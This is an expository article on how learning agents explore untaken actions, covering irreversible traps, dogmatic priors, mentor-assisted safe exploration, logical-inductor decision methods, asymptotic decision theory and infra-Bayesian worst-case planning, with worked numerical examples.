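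Incapacitation, the alternative to destruction, may be less alarming than it sounds. In the proof, an agent is incapacitated if it no longer has opportunities to destroy itself, and this can happen because its designers have made its surroundings safe. But Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a lot of its abilities to reach this condition. They also compare safe training to raising a child, where parents try to make sure that a mistake can break an arm but not a neck.

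The theorem applies only to agents that must succeed even in the far-fetched environment where the eleventh try leads to heaven. A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possible environment by its probability, can decide that such an environment is too unlikely to justify another try. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A new action gives nothing at first, may start giving a reward of 1 from some unknown round onward, and has a prior probability of one half of never doing so. The new action is worth trying on the first round. But if the agent tries it on round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks with the familiar action and never discovers the reward, even if the new action starts giving it on round 150.

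### A fear that experience can't correct

How much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all. AIXI is an idealized agent that gives every computable environment some probability and maximizes its expected reward.

Choose any computable policy, such as always taking the five. Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*, which gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and pays nothing forever after it deviates. For a small number δ, the agent gives this threatening world a probability of 1/(1 + δ). It gives the remaining probability, δ/(1 + δ), to its ordinary beliefs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most

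δ / (1 + δ),

which is less than δ. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects to earn more than δ by obeying. With δ = 0.01, it is 99 percent sure that deviating leads to hell. It keeps following a policy that pays 0.02, even if the alternative would really pay 1.

A dogmatic prior can thus keep an agent on any bandit arm with a positive expected reward. It can also make the agent predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, although random guessing would get half right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that don't include the agent's own mixture of beliefs.

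Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they find it hard to define a natural one. AIXI's prior gives higher probability to environments with shorter programs in a chosen programming language. One might require that translating programs from a standard language into the chosen one adds only a few bits. The dogmatic prior with δ = 0.01 meets this requirement, since translation adds at most seven bits.

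Experience can't correct the fear because an agent that obeys would observe the same things in the threatening world as in the ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities. The odds in favor of the threatening world, which start at 100 to 1, are therefore still 100 to 1 after a million rounds.

An obedient agent can't tell whether its fear of deviating is justified, because it has the same observations and assigns the same odds to hell either way. Forced exploration would help an agent whose fear is false but ruin one whose fear is justified. Suppose obeying pays 0.5 forever, while deviating pays either 1 forever or nothing forever. Deviating is the better bet only if the probability of hell is below one half, and the agent can get that probability only from its prior or from outside information, such as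 a known relation between actions or the results of someone else's trial.

### What the designer has to know

Methods for *safe exploration* supply this information. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. A *shield* is a program that checks the agent's proposed actions and replaces any that are forbidden. Both can work well when the designer can say in advance which actions are dangerous, but a shield with a faulty model of the dangers lets harmful actions through.

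Some constrained methods don't require the designer to know the safety limits in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) reports that two of these methods guarantee safety, but they assume instead that the agent knows one strictly safe policy, observes the safety costs and regularly returns to the start. Limiting the average cost is also not enough when the harm is permanent. An agent that keeps its risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per round has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

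An agent can also start from situations the designer knows to be safe and move outward cautiously. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow an action only if the agent can probably return afterwards, or only if the action probably leads to a state similar to those the agent has seen. The first kind assumes that the agent can judge whether a step is reversible, and the second assumes that similar states are about equally dangerous. These methods may leave a falsely low estimate uncorrected when the agent can reach a good state only through unfamiliar ones.

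An agent can crash repeatedly in a simulator without real-world harm, but what it learns is only as accurate as the simulator. Kosoy's examples of tasks for which simulators may not be good enough include controlling a spacecraft and performing surgery. Logged data, such as recordings of human drivers, provide real-world evidence without new risk. But they rarely contain actions that careful people avoid, so the agent may have no more evidence about those actions than a greedy learner would.

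### Pessimists and mentors

A *mentor* is a person or trusted program that chooses an action for the agent when asked. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with an agent designed to be pessimistic about the unknown. The agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

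Suppose a familiar action yields a reward of 0.6 in every model. A new action yields 1 in a model with probability 0.90 and 0 in two others, with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. An ordinary Bayesian agent takes the new action because its expected reward is 0.90. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the two most probable models and takes the familiar action because the new one yields 0 in one of them.

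Pessimism alone would cause lock-in, so the agent sometimes defers to the mentor. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst case, by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, with a suitable set of models and enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent.

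These results require the agent's initial beliefs to include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and the calculations are intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter still prefer having the agent defer to the mentor over having the mentor step in only to stop bad actions, because a mentor who would never carry out some complicated, dangerous series of actions may still fail to recognize the danger when the agent begins it.

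The 2020 paper on asymptotically optimal agents also tests a less pessimistic design called *Mentee*, which defers to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so deferring becomes rare. Cohen and colleagues tested it in a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points every round forever. The mentor avoided the traps, whose locations it knew, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 7 percent of steps and scored higher than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

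This was a small test in an artificial world, and it compared average rewards rather than the number of agents that fell into traps. Mentee's guarantee also covers only its exploration. Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own judgment, which may be wrong about an unfamiliar state.

### Kosoy's delegating agent

Kosoy's agent also asks for help, and there is a bound on how much it loses. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor, which Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability.

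The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy under it for a number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor would sometimes take that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates the choice to the advisor and observes what the advisor does. In the example with two worlds, one delegation is enough, because the advisor's choice shows which action is safe.

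The guarantee depends on the discount factor γ, as used in Q-learning. Let α = 1 − γ, so that the agent looks ahead about 1/α rounds. Kosoy proves that its total regret is at most proportional to

α^(−3/4),

while the number of delegations grows roughly like α^(−1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret grows by a factor of 1,000, so its average loss per round can fall to a tenth. It needs only about ten times as many delegations.

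A small risk remains because the agent discards hypotheses that become very improbable, and one of them may be true. The designer must also set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor, and the proof covers only a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses.

With an advisor, the agent doesn't have to explore, but the advisor must sometimes take the good action. If the advisor never took the ten because it falsely believed it was worth nothing, the agent would have no evidence that taking the ten was safe. Kosoy rules this out by requiring the advisor to take an optimal action with some minimum probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 in some state, the agent may have to delegate about 1,000 times there before it sees the action.

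### When no situation occurs twice

A robot that almost never sees the same image twice can't ask about every state separately. Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each round to get the overall chance, as in the survival calculation above. This standard is stricter than requiring the average risk per round to go to zero, which ε = 1/t achieves even though the agent still dies eventually.

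They first prove that an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of rounds almost certainly causes a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can avoid this outcome if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent must also be able to *generalize locally*, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

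Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards. Their agent works out what it would do by itself, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks. They prove that over T rounds, both its regret compared with the mentor and its number of questions grow at most roughly like

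T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. They believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

The guarantee weakens quickly as *n* grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one dimension and a million rounds asks for help in about 3 percent of them. With ten dimensions it asks in about 53 percent, and reducing that to 1 percent would take about 10⁴⁴ rounds. The bound on the agent's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks at the same slow rate. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which researchers don't yet know how to build. The result is a theorem without experiments, so it doesn't show how many accidents such an agent would have in practice.

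### Why an empty threat doesn't teach a learner

With the chicken rule, an agent that reasons by proof can judge a fatal action without performing it. Suppose the agent can drink water, worth 10, or poison, worth −1,000,000, and can prove both payoffs from the universe's code. If its logic is sound, the rule never makes it drink the poison. It compares the two correct payoffs and drinks the water every time it faces the choice.

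This safety depends on the agent's logic being consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so the rule would make the agent take whichever action it checks first, even if that is the poison.

The threat removes a source of false conclusions, but it adds no information about the poison. The agent gets that information from the universe's code. An agent that learns from experience doesn't have the code, so it would learn nothing from a threat it never carried out.

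Under ε-chicken, the agent does carry out the threat. With ε = 0.01, it has to drink the poison as soon as it is more than 99 percent sure that it won't.

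## Ways to learn about untaken actions without unpredictable trials

In Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, unpredictable exploration doesn't show the agent what an action yields when others expect the agent to take it. *Predictable Exploration* considers fixing this by exploring on a schedule that others can foresee.

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 × P − 1 and two-boxing pays 10 × P, where P is the market's price for one-boxing. Suppose the agent explores on every hundredth round, alternating between the two actions, and everyone knows the schedule. P is then close to 1 on the rounds scheduled for one-boxing, where the agent gets about 9, and close to 0 on those scheduled for two-boxing, where it gets almost nothing. These trials correctly show that a habit of one-boxing pays better.

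But the agent's own market can predict the schedule too. If the agent habitually takes both boxes, the market assigns a probability near zero to its taking one box on a round with no scheduled exploration. This again leaves the conditional expectation undefined or lets the rich trader's bets influence it. The scheduled trials don't fix this, because they settle only the contracts for the scheduled rounds.

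In games, an agent can also learn the wrong thing from foreseeable trials. In the investment game with a growth factor of 1.8, an opponent who knows what the agent will do this round gains 20 cents by defecting, whether the agent cooperates or defects. The opponent therefore defects, and the agent earns $1.80 from foreseeable cooperation and $2.00 from foreseeable defection, so it learns to defect. In matching pennies, the agent should randomize between its actions, but it can't learn this from trials of single actions.

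### Trying out policies instead of actions

The agent could instead explore whole policies. In a game, a policy can be a rule that sets the agent's probability of cooperating based on its forecast of what the other player will do. *Predictable Exploration* gives the example of *NicerBot*, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other player cooperating.

Suppose NicerBot adds 0.05. In the investment game, a player who cooperates with probability *q* against a partner who cooperates with probability *p* gets an average of

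2 − 0.2q + 1.8p dollars.

Against NicerBot, *p* is q + 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. An opponent that never cooperates gets $2.09. The most it can get is $3.61, by cooperating 95 percent of the time. NicerBot then earns $3.51, far more than the $2.00 from mutual defection. If the opponent can see when the agent is trying out NicerBot, the agent can learn that this policy pays well and adopt it on other rounds. Because of the extra 0.05, two NicerBots push each other up to full cooperation, whereas players who only matched each other could stay at mutual defection.

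This works only if the opponent responds to the policy. LIEDT and LICDT defect against NicerBot because they treat its forecast as fixed when they choose. A shrewder opponent might also defect against NicerBot and cooperate only when the agent tries something more generous, to teach the agent generosity. Exploring policies also does not solve the first difficulty, since an agent that foresees which policy it will use has no reliable estimates for the others.

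### Letting an earlier stage of the market decide

One way around this difficulty is to use the same market at two stages, as Demski does in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. For decision *n*, the agent first runs the market for a shorter time f(n) and picks the policy with the highest expected utility at that stage, except when it occasionally explores. It then runs the market up to time *n* and feeds the later prices into the policy, which outputs an action. If f(n) were the square root of *n*, the agent would use the market's prices at time 1,000 to pick its policy for decision 1,000,000.

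The early market can't predict its own exploration, so it gives every policy a positive probability and its estimates stay meaningful. Other agents that run their markets for longer can predict this exploration, so the trials show what happens when those agents expect the policy being tried.

The list of policies has to grow over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, most policies have inaccurate estimates, and the market probably overrates the one with the highest estimate. With slow enough growth, a trader can profit by betting against the top-rated policies as a group, which corrects the error.

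This agent learns to take the ten in the five-and-ten problem. It also does well in several problems where knowing too much hurts an agent:

- In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing time than the predictor. An agent that has already worked out the forecast takes both boxes, and the predictor learns to expect this. The early market doesn't know the forecast yet and expects it to match the policy, so it picks one-boxing.
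- In *counterfactual mugging*, suppose a predictor looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for 1 unit. If it is even, it gives the agent 10 units, but only if the agent would have paid in the odd case. Before anyone knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. An agent that already knows the digit is odd sees only a loss of 1.
- In XOR Blackmail, the early market compares whole policies, so it refuses to pay even against a perfect predictor.

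It fails in Troll Bridge. However slowly f(n) grows, the early market eventually has enough time to find the proof against crossing.

### How early is early enough

The early market must run long enough to form sensible beliefs but stop before it learns whatever would spoil the decision. abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing f(n). In counterfactual mugging, a slower-growing f(n) lets the agent pay even when the digit is fairly easy to calculate, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies.

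Sometimes no stage may be early enough. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent's program only after checking that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. When the agent's existence is still uncertain under the market's prices, planting comes out as the better choice. But if the market's axioms already imply that the agent exists, planting appears to have only a downside.

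Richard Ngo suggests in the comments that a still earlier market, run for time f(f(n)), could decide how to use the one at f(n). Martín Soto replies that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also give more power to a market with very little information. He thinks no general solution exists, because an agent would need to know in advance which information to ignore. Designers can only look for choices of f(n) that work well in practice.

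Agents that reason by proof can't easily use the same method. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor with a stronger logic but less time than the agent. To know that it should stop and take one box, the agent would have to prove both that the predictor still has time to prove the agent's choice and that the predictor's proofs are reliable. Because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the commenter doubts that any search length allows both. A logical inductor can learn from experience to trust the predictor, so it is more likely to have a stage at which it believes both.

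### When the agent knows whether it will explore

Early exploration moves the problem of undefined estimates to the later market, whose prices may show exactly which actions the agent won't take. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes a test that isolates this difficulty. The agent starts with accurate beliefs about its environment and its own behavior, then observes something that may reveal whether it is about to explore. For every action, it must output a probability distribution over what would happen. It usually takes the action with the best distribution, and occasionally an exploratory one. A good agent earns a high reward and accurately predicts the result of the action it takes.

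Suppose the ten-dollar bill is counterfeit and worthless on 40 percent of days, and the observation reveals both whether it is genuine and whether the agent will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can use ordinary conditional probabilities, since exploration gives both actions a positive probability. It values the ten at $6, takes it whenever it isn't exploring, and earns about $6 a day. An ideal agent would take the ten when it is genuine and the five otherwise, earning 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $5 = $8 a day.

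An agent that updates on the observation may still fail to earn the $8. On a day when it sees that the ten is genuine and that it won't explore, it may already be certain which bill it will take. Taking the other bill then has probability zero, so the agent has nothing to compare. The post offers the test as a way to recognize a better agent, but doesn't say how such an agent would get its estimates.

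### Testing promises

The proposals so far still ask what an untaken action would have paid. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer avoid this question in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which defines a reward only for the option the agent actually takes. Their agent considers many *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option on each round and promise a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also states its own estimate of the reward it will get. It is rational if it meets two conditions:

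- In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the five pays 0.5, the ten pays 1, and one hypothesis recommends the ten and promises 1. If an agent always took the five, its estimates could average at most about 0.5, so the hypothesis would keep promising more than the agent estimated. The agent would then have to test the hypothesis, and every test would pay exactly the promised 1. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis more than finitely often. Its estimate has to rise to 1, which it can justify only by taking the ten on nearly every round.

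An auction can implement the theory. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round. Its allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total given to all hypotheses per round falls toward zero.

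A false hypothesis loses its budget when it wins, and the agent doesn't test it again until the budget has built back up. Suppose the hypothesis promises 1 for a worthless action, receives an allowance of 1/n on round *n*, and competes with an honest hypothesis that bids 0.5. After each failure it must accumulate a little more than 0.5, so the round number grows by about 65 percent between tests. The agent tests it only about 14 times between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. A hypothesis whose promises are fulfilled recovers its budget and can go on winning.

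The promises also make up for the lack of random trials. An agent that compared two rules only by their average rewards might test the better rule in rounds when all the options were poor and the worse rule in good rounds, and then prefer the worse rule. Random testing would even out such differences. In the auction, each hypothesis is judged against what it promised for that round, so a poor round doesn't count against a hypothesis that promised little.

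Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove several guarantees for such agents. If an efficient program can identify an option that gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. The agent also learns to value random rewards at their average, including rewards that only look random to it, such as those based on distant digits of π. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Some extra time is unavoidable, because otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it, and the agent would never test that prediction.

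The first guarantee implies that the agent learns to take one box when the predictor is reliable. The auction doesn't use random draws, so a predictor that can run the agent's program can also predict its tests. The agent therefore gets a high reward whenever it tests one-boxing and a low reward whenever it tests two-boxing. If the predictor knew only the agent's habits, an agent that usually two-boxes could test one-boxing and find the box empty, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

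The theory also handles a choice in which ordinary reasoning leads to a contradiction. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would take the 0.5 would conclude that the other option was better and switch. The auction agent tests the promise of 1, gets nothing each time, and settles on the 0.5.

In games, the guarantees are weaker. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. More generally, they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure by a fixed action. Patterns with very little cooperation also meet this condition, so the theory doesn't ensure cooperation.

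The agent also has to keep testing hypotheses that repeatedly predict more reward than it estimates, and it ignores how its choices affect later rounds. It therefore has no protection against an action that destroys it. *Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than the cost, including the risk of permanent harm. An agent can also learn about most dangerous actions from other evidence. For example, small tests in empty areas can show how dangerous a nuclear arsenal is without anyone launching it. The usual decision problems for logical inductors don't allow this kind of planning, because they score each round separately.

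### Models that take the agent as input

*Asymptotic decision theory*, which researchers developed in late 2016, tries to judge untaken actions by calculation. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with a finite list of models of its environment. Each model is a program that takes in a strategy and outputs a payoff, and the agent can estimate this payoff for strategies it doesn't use. The agent makes its choice in three steps:

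1. It puts itself into each model and discards those that don't predict its actual payoff.
2. Among the remaining models, it picks the one in which its best available strategy would earn the most.
3. It follows that strategy.

Suppose the agent has been taking the five. Its payoffs fit both the true model and a false one in which the ten pays nothing. The agent picks the true model because it allows a higher payoff, and takes the ten. The false model predicted a payoff of zero, so the agent discards it after receiving ten. Optimism about models leads the agent to try the ten, just as optimistic starting values would lead a reinforcement learner to try it.

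The agent doesn't need exploration steps, and it takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor. The true model puts the strategy "always take one box" into both the agent and the predictor, so the calculation includes the strategy's effect on the forecast. But the agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and it can't plan a series of actions because it treats each choice separately.

Its optimism also requires a finite list of models. Suppose a button gives an electric shock every time. An infinite list could include a model in which the button gives one shock and then a reward of 1 on every later press, another in which it gives two shocks before the rewards start, and so on. However many shocks the agent gets, some model not yet ruled out predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing.

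In another failure case, an agent chooses between two boxes, one of which is shiny and worth $10 in itself. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box it expects the agent's decision theory not to choose. The agent ends up choosing each box about half the time. The calculation values a fixed choice of either box at about $500, because the predictor would still be forecasting the original agent. The agent never gets the $1,000 and earns about $5 a round. It keeps overrating the option it didn't take, which is the opposite of lock-in. In the comments, the author agrees that this case doesn't work against the original version of the theory, which is harder to predict.

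The original proof that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list also contained an error. It assumed that if two strategies earn the same, a mixture of them does too. This fails in a game where the agent and its opponent each get 1 if their moves match. Always choosing left and always choosing right can each earn 1, but two players who independently toss coins match only half the time.

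The game of chicken caused another problem. Suppose the agent plays against an identical agent. In one of its models, the opponent always makes the same move as the agent, so the agent should usually swerve. In another, the opponent keeps acting as the agent normally does, even when the agent changes its move. If the agent usually swerves, the second model predicts a high reward for driving straight, so the agent starts to use that model. The opponent does the same, and they sometimes crash. Both models can pass the first step because they make the same predictions about what happens when the agent plays as it normally does.

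*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) adds a stricter check. A model must give about the same payoff for an action as the agent expects conditional on taking it. These conditional estimates are unreliable for a model the agent almost never uses, so the check weights any disagreement by the probability of using the model. The post proves that if the true model passes the checks and its payoffs are learnable, the agent's average loss compared with using that model then goes to zero. Extending this result to a growing list of models is difficult, mainly because nobody knows how to ensure that the true model passes. The post suggests that the wait for it to pass could be too long for any program to calculate in advance.

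### Planning for the worst case

An *infra-Bayesian* agent uses a set of probability distributions to handle possibilities it can't assign sensible probabilities to. It rates each policy by the lowest expected reward that policy gets across the set, then picks the policy with the highest rating. It can still use ordinary probabilities for the possibilities it can assign them to. Because the agent rates policies, its hypotheses can include how a predictor would respond to each one.

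Aryal and colleagues built a small agent of this kind, the one that takes one box when the predictor is accurate enough. They also tested it on two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change every round. Arm 1's chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent compared the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulled arm 2.

Choosing arm 2 guarantees at least 0.4 a round on average. But if the true probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent averages 0.3 a round less than it would on arm 1, forever, and even a long record of wins on arm 1 wouldn't change its choice. The researchers defend this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look good and then lower its payoff. The Bayesian agents they used for comparison were certain of particular extreme probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that considered all the allowed probabilities equally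 likely would also choose arm 2.

In another experiment, the agents could learn which of two arms gave rewards more often. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considered both kinds of world without assigning them probabilities.

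| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its initial probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
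| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right initial probability, but it had the advantage of not needing that probability. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a high regret of 39.6, equal to 99 pulls of the worse arm at a loss of 0.4 each. Once the agent has learned which arm gives a reward more often, it has to allow for a trap on that arm, so it avoids the arm and gets no further evidence about whether the trap exists.

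The program handles only small problems without changing states, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies learning in this setting mathematically. Its example is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can give only a range of possibilities for how people behave. Each of the robot's models assigns such a range to every action, and an adversary may choose anything within it, taking past rounds into account. The paper measures regret against the best average reward that a true model guarantees. By this measure, the agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret, because the ranges guarantee an average reward of only 0.4.

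Appel and Kosoy's agent may have several models and has to learn which guarantees hold. Suppose that under another model, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.6 in every round. If this model is true, an agent with low regret has to earn about 0.6 a round, so it can't ignore arm 1. The algorithm draws its actions from a distribution that balances immediate reward against information that would tell the models apart. For problems with finitely many states that restart after each episode, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. They don't have an efficient way to run the algorithm. It also still learns about neglected actions by sometimes taking them.
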